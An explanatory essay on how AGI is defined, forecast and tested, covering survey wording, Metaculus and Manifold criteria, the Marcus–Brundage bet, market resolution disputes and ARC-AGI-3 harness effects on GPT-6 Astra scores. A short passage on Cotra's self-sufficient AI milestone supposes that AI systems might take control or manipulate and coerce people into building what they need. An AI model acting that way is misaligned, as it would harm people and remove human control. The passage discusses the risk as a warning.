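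OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, proposed a related measure, the employment test, which tracks the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. It can show progress without having to name a moment when AGI arrives. Definitions based on work measure something that matters to nearly everyone, but they mix ability with economics. A company might replace a clerk with a worse system because it is cheap and works all night, and some human abilities have no labour market.

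The charter's wording has already led to a dispute. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met or nearly met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, partly because the model could not run a vending machine at a profit. The charter doesn't list the work that counts, so readers can't tell from it whether running a vending machine should count.

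The *Levels of AGI* framework handles autonomy better than the other families do because it states exactly what part autonomy plays. The advantage of the psychological definition is that its ten faculties come from a theory of human abilities that predates the debate about AGI, so a developer can't quietly drop the ones at which its system is weak. But a test that measures memory in people may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

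Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", rather than as an amount of skill. He adjusts that efficiency for priors (what the system had built in before it started), experience (the practice it received) and generalisation difficulty (how far the tasks differ from that practice). A system counts as more intelligent if it copes with less familiar tasks, or if it needs less built-in knowledge or practice to do so.

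If two people reach the same standard in Swedish, one after 100 hours of lessons and the other after 1,000, the faster learner looks more able, unless he grew up speaking Norwegian. On Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, Deep Blue showed hardly any intelligence because it couldn't learn another game. Joscha Bach's complaint about systems that need the whole internet to learn is also about efficiency.

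The ARC-AGI benchmarks apply this definition by setting unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. Critics say the benchmarks may only measure skill at that kind of puzzle. Defenders say the puzzles are deliberately varied, so a system that fails them has a real gap. Both could be right, because a system's failure at something nearly everyone can do reveals more than its success.

### One claim under five definitions

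Aguilera Briones's framework is for people who must adopt a definition somebody else wrote, such as a regulator in a country with no leading AI developer. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria. A good definition leads to a test on which competent people would agree, requires breadth across very different subjects, specifies whether the system must act on its own, names the standard or comparison group, and keeps the same meaning from year to year. Aguilera Briones refuses to add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is supposed to expose.

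Aguilera Briones tried the framework on a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The bottom row of the table gives the result under each family.

| | Task performance | Paid work | Levels | Psychological profile | Learning efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to an agreed test | Partial | Partial | Partial | High | High |
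| Requires breadth | Low | Partial | High | High | High |
| Clear about autonomy | Low | Partial | High | Partial | Partial |
| Names the standard | Low | Partial | Partial | High | High |
| Stable over time | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Is the claim correct? | Yes, if one accepts the chosen tasks | Undecided without evidence on jobs | No, only "emerging" AGI | No | No |

The claim passes only under the most permissive family of definitions. Much of its appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which sounds demanding, but the system only has to beat that adult on tasks that someone selected. The psychological definition is stricter because a system has to match the adult in all ten faculties, and a 2025 evaluation found serious weaknesses in long-term memory.

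Someone who believes the claim can answer that the stricter definitions set the bar in the wrong place, and that a system that does most of what educated adults do for a living shouldn't also need a human kind of memory. Aguilera Briones accepts this argument as legitimate, but it is about which definition should apply. People should make it openly, before they announce a result.

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may change the definition. Aguilera Briones does not score these answers, because a company with money at stake can still write a good definition, but they are worth recording. OpenAI, for example, could profit from announcing AGI while raising money and from denying it while facing regulation, and its charter does not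 assign anyone to decide whether AGI has been reached.

The ratings deserve some caution because one person, Aguilera Briones, chose and grouped the definitions, wrote the scoring rules, did all the scoring and composed the claim. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and notes that nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same ratings. The comparison is also a little unfair to the performance family. Aguilera Briones scored published texts for the other four families, but assembled the performance definition from common phrases rather than taking it from a single author. A published performance definition can do better, as Mollick's does by naming a comparison group.

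The verdicts in the bottom row are also out of date, because they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The "no" under learning efficiency was based on a competition whose best entry solved 24 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. That reason no longer holds now that GPT-6 Astra has a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't prove a "yes", because a high score alone doesn't show how much practice the model needed.

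The ratings are also meant for one purpose, a public yes-or-no verdict. Aguilera Briones expects the criteria to carry different weights for other purposes. People who only want a common vocabulary can put up with vagueness. Forecasters may prefer a definition tied to a measurable trend, even if it would make a poor public standard, and people planning precautions can tolerate more false alarms.

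### How wording moves forecasts

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, using two differently worded questions. The median was 2047 among those asked when machines without human help could beat people on quality and cost at every task, and 2116 among those asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so Sarma and colleagues are mistaken in saying that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as ability.

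Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which also exceeded sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. Framing may not fully explain it, because respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the survey's designers do. The questions also had different lead-ins. Before giving a date for all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of such a job first may well lead people to give a later date. Only the people answering about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

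The same definition can produce different dates depending on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked some people when the milestone would have a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, and others how likely it was to be feasible by certain years. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead of a single median. Its pooled answers about tasks and occupations give a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

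The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a newer survey of its panel from April and May 2026, defines the milestone in more detail. It counts a system as AGI if it is commercially available and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute fixed the human standard at 2025 performance so that it would not rise as workers got better tools.

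The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates can't be compared directly with the earlier survey's 2047 because the milestones are too different. The newer milestone is easier in that it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person, but harder in that it sets the bar at the 90th percentile rather than at a typical worker.

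A headline can also easily omit that panellists gave the year on the assumption that AGI would arrive before 2100, which the median expert thought only 80 per cent likely. Half of 80 per cent is 40, so the answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Panellists were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may be some time after it does. The institute's own wording is not entirely consistent either. A footnote describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

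These dates may be too late in any case. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. There was a sign of this during the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey, which asked about METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For 80 per cent success, experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

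Asking about a vaguer term may produce much earlier forecasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expect "AGI-like" systems within a few years. A system could be AGI-like under any of the five families, so the gap between that answer and 2050 may be due as much to the looser wording as to disagreement about AI.

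### Milestones made for one purpose

Some forecasters avoid the term and define a milestone to suit the question they want to answer. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) want to know how soon AI could take over programming at the companies that build it. Their milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition requires no list of tasks or comparison group because it depends only on which loss would hurt the company more.

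The arrival of an Automated Coder is still hard to predict or detect, since companies rarely have to make the choice that defines it. Lifland and colleagues first estimated the date from METR's time horizons, but they admit that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now also use AI companies' revenue and, as their preferred method, estimates of how much AI speeds up the companies' engineers.

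Cotra wants to know whether AI systems could take over the world, so in Planned Obsolescence she proposes watching for a self-sufficient AI population. This means a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, etch it into chips and construct buildings for them. As the old supplies ran out, they would also need to find new materials and invent new technology.

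One merit Cotra sees in this milestone is its direct link to the danger she studies. AI systems that killed everyone before they could survive without humans would also destroy themselves. She also finds the milestone vivid enough to bring out disagreements that a phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks" conceals. In early 2026 she thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She expects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that view crazy.

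The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. If AI systems could run a power station but people still ran it, the AI population would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra counts the deployment requirement as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper, and thinks that anyone who doubts this disagrees with her substantially about the future. But if the milestone arrived late, it would be hard to tell whether the systems had been too weak or companies had been slow to use them.

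Cotra expects a period in which AI systems do most of the research and robots do much of the physical work, while people still fill in here and there. Nobody would be sure how replaceable those people were. No one can run the decisive experiment of removing them, so a judge would have to list the jobs that people still did and estimate whether machines could take them over before something essential broke down.

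Cotra's milestone would also be a poor trigger for precautions, and she warns against waiting for it. AI systems might take control while they still need people for physical work, or become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lack.

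## Writing criteria that can be clearly met or failed

A definition can settle a forecast or a contract only if people working independently would apply it the same way. Whoever turns it into a criterion has to decide which system counts, what it must do, how well and by when, what evidence is acceptable, and who will judge. They also have to decide what happens if nobody runs the test, or if the test no longer exists when someone needs it.

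One person made most of these decisions in a few lines on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. In *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?*, the milestone would be reached when the question's author got a single AI to do more than five of the tasks on a list without much effort on prompting. The author was the judge, offered to publish the AI's answers, and promised to keep their stake below 50 units of play money. They decided that the milestone was reached in 2025. This works because the tasks only need to matter to one person and nobody else has to accept the result.

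Criteria for public use need more detail, first about the system being tested, including its harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the organisation's standard harness, but the same model scored about 99 per cent with a different one. If a criterion required 90 per cent and did not specify the harness, Astra would have failed it with the standard harness and met it with the other.

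The choice of judge also matters. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on whether "industry experts" agreed, and one trader declined to bet because such experts are biased. A criterion also needs a fallback in case no result appears. In Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, if nobody had published a relevant result by the deadline, the author would estimate the probability that an existing system could have succeeded after four months of one engineer's work, and the market would pay out in that proportion.

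### The two Metaculus questions

People often cite two Metaculus questions as forecasts of AGI, one about "weakly general" AI and the other about "general" AI. Each requires a single system to meet four conditions. The system must also be "unified", rather than four specialised programs bundled together, so that it could, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or report its progress in a video game.

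| Question | Condition | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize | Outdated, because the contest ended after 2019 |
| Weakly general | Score 90 per cent on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Easy, and no longer good evidence of common sense |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics exam from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | The score is easy, but the limit on training data is very hard to check |
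| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Holding up the question |
| General | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine | Needs somebody to organise a proper test |
| General | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using robotic hands or similar equipment | Probably the hardest of the four |
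| General | Average 90 per cent on the MMLU exam questions, with at least 75 per cent in every subject | Nearly saturated, though wrong answers in the key can cost a good system marks |
| General | Solve 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably easy, but developers rarely report the score now |

Applied literally, the SAT condition might exclude every leading language model. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of internet text, which must contain more than ten SAT exams. The limit made sense in 2020 as a way to stop a program from memorising the exam. Its wording could now imply that a model which proves new theorems has failed at school mathematics, a conclusion few people would accept.

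In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, Mollick thought only the Atari condition was left to meet. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 game, the player explores an underground maze and rarely scores, so a program that learns from its score has little to learn from. The 100-hour limit was meant to test how fast a system learns. Its meaning is less clear for a language model that has read walkthroughs, because the condition counts hours of play and has no rule about reading. Developers also have little reason to spend time on an old Atari game when they can advertise harder achievements.

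The forecasts suggest that something other than AI ability is delaying the milestone. In June 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was 7 February 2027. By June 2026, after a year of rapid progress, it had moved sixteen months later, to 23 June 2028. Later in 2026, the median was 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. Forecasters may well be predicting when somebody will bother to run the Atari test and get the result accepted.

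The forecast for the other question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has moved the opposite way. In October 2025, forecasters expected "general" AI in June 2033. By early December 2026, the estimate was 15 April 2030. Both questions remained open.

A system could also meet all the conditions of the harder question and still disappoint people. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets people bet on whether its author will feel comfortable calling whichever system settles the Metaculus question AGI. The price implied a 76 per cent chance that the author will not. Very few people had traded, so the number is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable because none of the eight conditions requires a system to do a job.

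### The arithmetic of joint conditions

A criterion with several conditions is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of four conditions by some date. If the conditions are independent, so that meeting one has no bearing on the others, the chance of meeting all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

If a milestone has four conditions, each with an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four depends on how the conditions are related. It is 80 per cent if they are always met or failed together, for example because one advance in AI would satisfy them all. It could be as low as 20 per cent if the system never fails more than one condition at a time, because the four 20 per cent chances of failure then add up to 80 per cent.

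Forecasters therefore need to know how the conditions are related as well as how hard each one is. Conditions that depend on the same ability, such as two written exams, will tend to be met or failed together. Passing a written exam and assembling a model car with a robot probably have much less in common.

A milestone with several required conditions is reached only when the last one is met. If AI meets three conditions in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the fourth in 2031, the milestone arrives in 2031. The forecast date for the slowest condition can still be too early for the whole set. If two independent conditions each have a 50 per cent chance of being met by 2030, there is only a 25 per cent chance that both will be.

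If the first three conditions for "weakly general" AI are now nearly certain to be met, the chance of meeting all four is almost exactly the chance of meeting the Atari condition. The answer then depends almost entirely on one game, although the question was designed to measure breadth.

### A bet on ten tasks

Requiring most of the conditions to be met, rather than all of them, stops a single odd one from deciding the result. One example is a bet dated 30 December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide.

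If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If *p* is the probability that AI succeeds, Brundage breaks even when

*p* × 2,000 = (1 − *p*) × 20,000,

which gives *p* = 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91 per cent. Someone in Brundage's position should accept these odds only if they think AI is more likely than that to succeed. The odds don't reveal Marcus's own estimate, since anyone who puts the probability below 91 per cent would be glad to take his side. Both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so what they are really betting on is who picks the charities. The break-even point is the same, but losing hurts less, which makes the odds weaker evidence of what Brundage believes.

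If AI had an 80 per cent chance of doing each of ten independent tasks, it would have a 68 per cent chance of doing at least eight. To raise that to 91 per cent, it would need about an 89 per cent chance on each task.

The bet also avoids the problem that has held up the Atari condition. A task counts if AI could feasibly do it with modest resources, even if nobody has tried. Marcus and Brundage suggest allowing $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The bet permits some tailoring of the system to each task, but not ten completely separate systems. The judges may have to estimate how a system would have done on tasks nobody has tried.

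On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, so he is not a neutral judge. The table summarises the public evidence.

| Task | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it | No known test on the bet's terms |
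| Do much the same for new novels | No known test on the bet's terms |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts | No known test, and a later clarification raised the standard to that of the *New York Times* |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Mixed results |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | No known test on the bet's terms |
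| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | AI has written programs as big as a web browser, but not perfectly |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | No known success |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No known success |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | AI has solved open problems in mathematics, but the judges would have to decide whether any was "paradigm-shifting" and how much people had helped |
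| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Looks within reach, since AI has produced many computer-checked proofs |

For the last task, a clarification suggests testing AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring it to succeed on all 20. Judges can count those successes, but they have no similar measure for "Pulitzer-calibre" and could reasonably disagree about almost any book. If AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, it has to succeed at every other task, including the bug-free code, which human programmers rarely manage at that length.

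Results from video games can be hard to turn into a verdict. GPT-6 Astra completed *Portal* on its own in 24 hours, at a cost of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. But *Portal* came out in 2007 and has many online guides, whereas the bet requires new games. Astra also got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour *Minecraft* test. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that it spent several hours farming potatoes after a monster blew it up. When researchers at Epoch AI had slightly older models play a card-based adventure game up to 30 times and encouraged them to take notes, the models' scores did not improve. Together with the ARC-AGI-3 scores, these results suggest that AI can learn some unfamiliar games but not yet "almost any".

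Taylor includes Marcus's prediction that no single system would do more than four of the tasks on the list by the end of 2025.

### Markets that pay on an announcement

Some prediction markets avoid all these difficulties by asking whether a company will announce AGI. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rule for one such market on Polymarket, which pays out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that the company has created an AGI. On 3 June 2026, the price implied a 12 per cent chance of such an announcement.

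This rule is easier to apply than a test of ten tasks, but it tests a statement rather than a system. The Information suggests that such prices may indicate when AGI will arrive, but they also depend on the company's incentives and how careful its lawyers are.

When a bet depends on what people say, those people can decide its outcome. *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets, describes a market where people bet on which words Coinbase's executives would use in a call with investors. At the end of the call, the chief executive mentioned the market and read out five of the words. He later described this as trolling.

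Even a rule about statements needs careful wording. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". It isn't clear whether anyone tried to settle the Polymarket question with this remark, but the question's wording suggests that it should not count. Brockman was an official representative, but he described an era and did not announce that OpenAI had created an AGI. Bauschard makes this distinction in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026). The rule could still cause a dispute because it accepts both official information and a consensus of credible reporting, but doesn't specify which prevails if they conflict.

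A market on the Kalshi exchange leaves less room for argument. Its rule, quoted in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, requires a company to state explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. Brockman's welcome would not meet this rule. Neither would a bare declaration that AGI is here, like the one by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Roytburg reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), because it doesn't say that a particular company has achieved AGI.

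### The letter and the spirit

An event may satisfy a criterion's wording but not its purpose, or the reverse, however carefully people write the criterion. Traders on Polymarket bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, which he had vowed not to do until the war was over. He then appeared in a jacket that was hard to classify. *Mantic Monday* reports that the people voting on the result switched sides several times before deciding that it was not a suit. A menswear writer thought the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not see it as one.

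In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, and the United States announced that it would run the country. Polymarket ruled that this was not an invasion, which it had defined as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Many people would call those events an invasion, but traders had bet on the written definition. A judge who replaces that definition with the word's ordinary meaning is unfair to the traders who read it carefully.

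AI milestones produce the same kind of argument. Traders in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* disagreed about a condition concerning the time before the contest. One trader thought it fair to test a newer model on the latest contest if the model had not seen the questions, but accepted that a strict reading would not allow this. A gold on such a test would still be good evidence of ability, but a forecaster who had relied on the timing could reasonably complain.

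Some disputes arise from errors in the source used to settle a question. A Kalshi market on the size of the Oscars audience was to be settled by the figure a major news source published. The *New York Times* published one figure within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi stuck with the first. A Polymarket market used a research institute's maps to decide whether Russia had captured a Ukrainian town. Hours before the deadline, the map changed to show a capture that had not happened, and Polymarket paid out on it. A waiting period for corrections would probably have prevented both mistakes.

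More detail helps, but *Mantic Monday* argues that nobody can specify every possible state of the world in advance. The writer of a criterion can at least state its purpose and tell judges when to consult that purpose. It is safest for judges to follow clear wording, even if the result seems silly, and to consult the purpose only where the wording has more than one reasonable meaning. A rule that gives silly results can be corrected separately for future cases.

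### A criterion written out

The criterion below is for a definition close to Mollick's. The numbers are only examples, and another writer could defend different ones.

1. *Purpose.* The test is to find out whether one AI system can do professional work on a computer about as well as most people who do it for a living. Judges may use this sentence only to choose between reasonable readings of the other clauses.
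2. *System.* One version of one model, with one harness, does all the tasks. Testers may supply different instructions and files for each task. Once testing begins, nobody may retrain the model, change the harness or help with the work.
3. *Tasks.* The organisers draw 20 occupations at random from an official list of those in which people work mainly at a computer. Each year, practitioners write 30 new tasks for each occupation, and the organisers keep them secret until testing ends.
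4. *Pass mark.* A group of practitioners in each occupation does the same tasks as the system. Assessors who hire such people accept or reject each piece of work without knowing its source. The system passes an occupation if they accept at least as large a share of its work as of the median practitioner's, and it must pass at least 16 of the 20.
5. *Cost.* The system may cost no more per task than a practitioner would normally charge.
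6. *Deadline.* The system must finish by 31 December 2029. The milestone's date is the day on which it finishes its last task, however long the judges take.
7. *Evidence.* Only results from this test count, and announcements do not. The organisers set aside money to test at least three leading systems every year, whether or not the developers are interested. After publishing the marks, they allow 60 days for corrections.
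8. *Judges.* Before testing begins, the organisers name three judges who have no financial interest in an AI company or in the result. The judges decide by majority and publish their reasons.
9. *Missing tests.* If the organisers cannot test an occupation, they replace it with the next one in the random draw. If they have tested no system by the deadline, the verdict is "undetermined", and nobody may treat it as a pass or a fail.

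## Setting the test conditions and the human comparison

The example criterion requires one model with one harness, but it doesn't specify which harness to use or how many times the system may try each task. Two careful teams could make different choices, test the same model and reach opposite verdicts. A score applies only to the model with the software, settings and budget used in the test, because changing any of them can change the result.

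The clearest case so far of test conditions affecting a score comes from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, where the ARC Prize Foundation recorded two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra by changing the harness.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers tried up to a million random moves to check that luck alone would not win any level after the first.

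Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation keeps the other 110 private, using half to test commercial models and half for its own competition. The public games are easier, and the foundation never puts scores from them on its official leaderboard.

To find games that people can solve, the foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person came for 90 minutes and received at least $115, plus $5 for every game solved. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The paper's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48 per cent.

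The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who finished it and calls this the human baseline. A system that finishes the level then scores

(human baseline ÷ system's actions)².

If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25 per cent for that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores nothing, later levels carry more weight, and a system gets only a little extra credit for beating the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs, which fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning.

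Squaring makes the scores easy to misread. A system that understood every game well enough to finish every level, but took 26 per cent more actions than the baseline on each, would score about 63 per cent. So would a system that matched the baseline on some levels and could not finish the rest, if the levels it finished carried 63 per cent of the weight.

### A harness that forgot

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5 per cent. The ARC Prize foundation then studied 160 recordings and reasoning records from two newer models, which did no better. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* attributes the failures to the models' reasoning. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did. The second level required the correct rule, and the model never recovered.

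OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but scored 7.8 per cent on these games. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to two features of the foundation's standard harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part.

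OpenAI changed both features. It kept the private reasoning from one turn to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the history when it gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The model wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer had to rediscover the rules before each move.

So part of the apparent inability to learn was forgetting caused by the software. A person who lost every thought between moves would play badly too. This casts some doubt on the foundation's earlier diagnosis, but OpenAI reported results with the new settings only for Sol, so the study doesn't show how much they would have helped Opus 4.7. The harness also wasn't the whole problem, since Sol stayed below OpenAI's own estimate for the average tester even with both changes.

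### Two scores for Astra

OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but the foundation has since checked the effect itself. It ran Astra on the 55 games for commercial models, once with its standard harness and once with a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's methods for keeping and summarising the model's reasoning. ARC Prize published the score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort. The table rounds costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

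| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

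The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra's worst result with the provider's harness was 34 points above its best with the standard one, and the better scores also cost less. With the standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning than with the "low" setting, so a tester who tried only "low" would have badly underrated it.

With the provider's harness at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This is stronger than beating the typical tester, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed the level. The comparison may slightly overstate Astra's advantage, since the testers' bonus rewarded winning in any number of moves and some of them may have been careless with actions.

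ARC Prize now reports that the leading models tend either to miss the point of a game or, once they grasp it, to play about as efficiently as people. The foundation had not expected this before the launch. It thought that an AI that solved a game might still need far more exploration than a person, and that efficiency would continue to separate the two. It reports that this is true of programs that search by brute force.

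The foundation had also announced at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it kept to that when a system reached such a score. Its reason is that the games are small and have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of what people deal with. The foundation set this limit before it knew the result, so it can't be accused of changing the standard afterwards. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a system can match people's efficiency without having formed the same concepts or revised the same guesses. That wouldn't change the score, but it weakens any prediction from these games to other tasks, because the prediction depends on the system solving problems as a person would.

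### Which harness is the right one?

The foundation designed its standard harness to give every company's model the same bare interface. Its human testers were ordinary people with no preparation, and it thinks a future AGI should manage under similar conditions. It also worries that results from an elaborate harness mostly reflect the cleverness of the people who built it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives good evidence for this. Researchers built harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on others. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but on another game it scored 0 with or without the harness. The foundation also released a harness that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

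OpenAI argues that a benchmark should test a model as people use it. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, which ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both preserve. A harness that discards this reasoning is biased against a model trained to use it. The two settings also contain no hints about the games, so the evidence against tailor-made harnesses hardly applies to them.

OpenAI has the better argument on the comparison with people. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking, and it is hard to see why a fair test would keep the model from doing the same. But the standard harness does test a useful ability, deciding what to write down. It lets a model carry forward its own notes, and Astra used them well, inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects and the moves it planned. The provider's harness makes this ability less necessary and also passes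 along reasoning that outsiders can't read, so they have less evidence of how the model succeeded.

A judge who wants to rank different companies' models on equal terms can reasonably use the standard score, and one who wants to know what a customer's system can do should use the provider's. ARC Prize now publishes both, but nobody should compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the rise was still enormous, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

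METR's procedure, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, avoids some of this argument. Staff first try a new model on a small practice set of tasks, where they choose a suitable harness and fix obvious problems. Then they run the model on a separate, larger set. The practice stage makes the test a fair measure of the model's abilities, and the second stage will reveal a harness that only suits the practice tasks.

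### Tools, money and repeated attempts

Testers also have to decide what tools to allow. The foundation tried Astra in a third harness, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no computer to program and no scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats Astra's result with this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare it with the human baseline.

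A more generous rule would give the AI and the humans the same tools. This is usually better for criteria about professional work, because professionals normally work with tools, as accountants do with spreadsheets.

A spending limit can also decide the verdict. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, so ten testers cost less than half as much per game as the model. Astra's near-perfect result would count if there were no limit, but not under a rule like the one in the example criterion, which caps a system's cost at what a person would charge.

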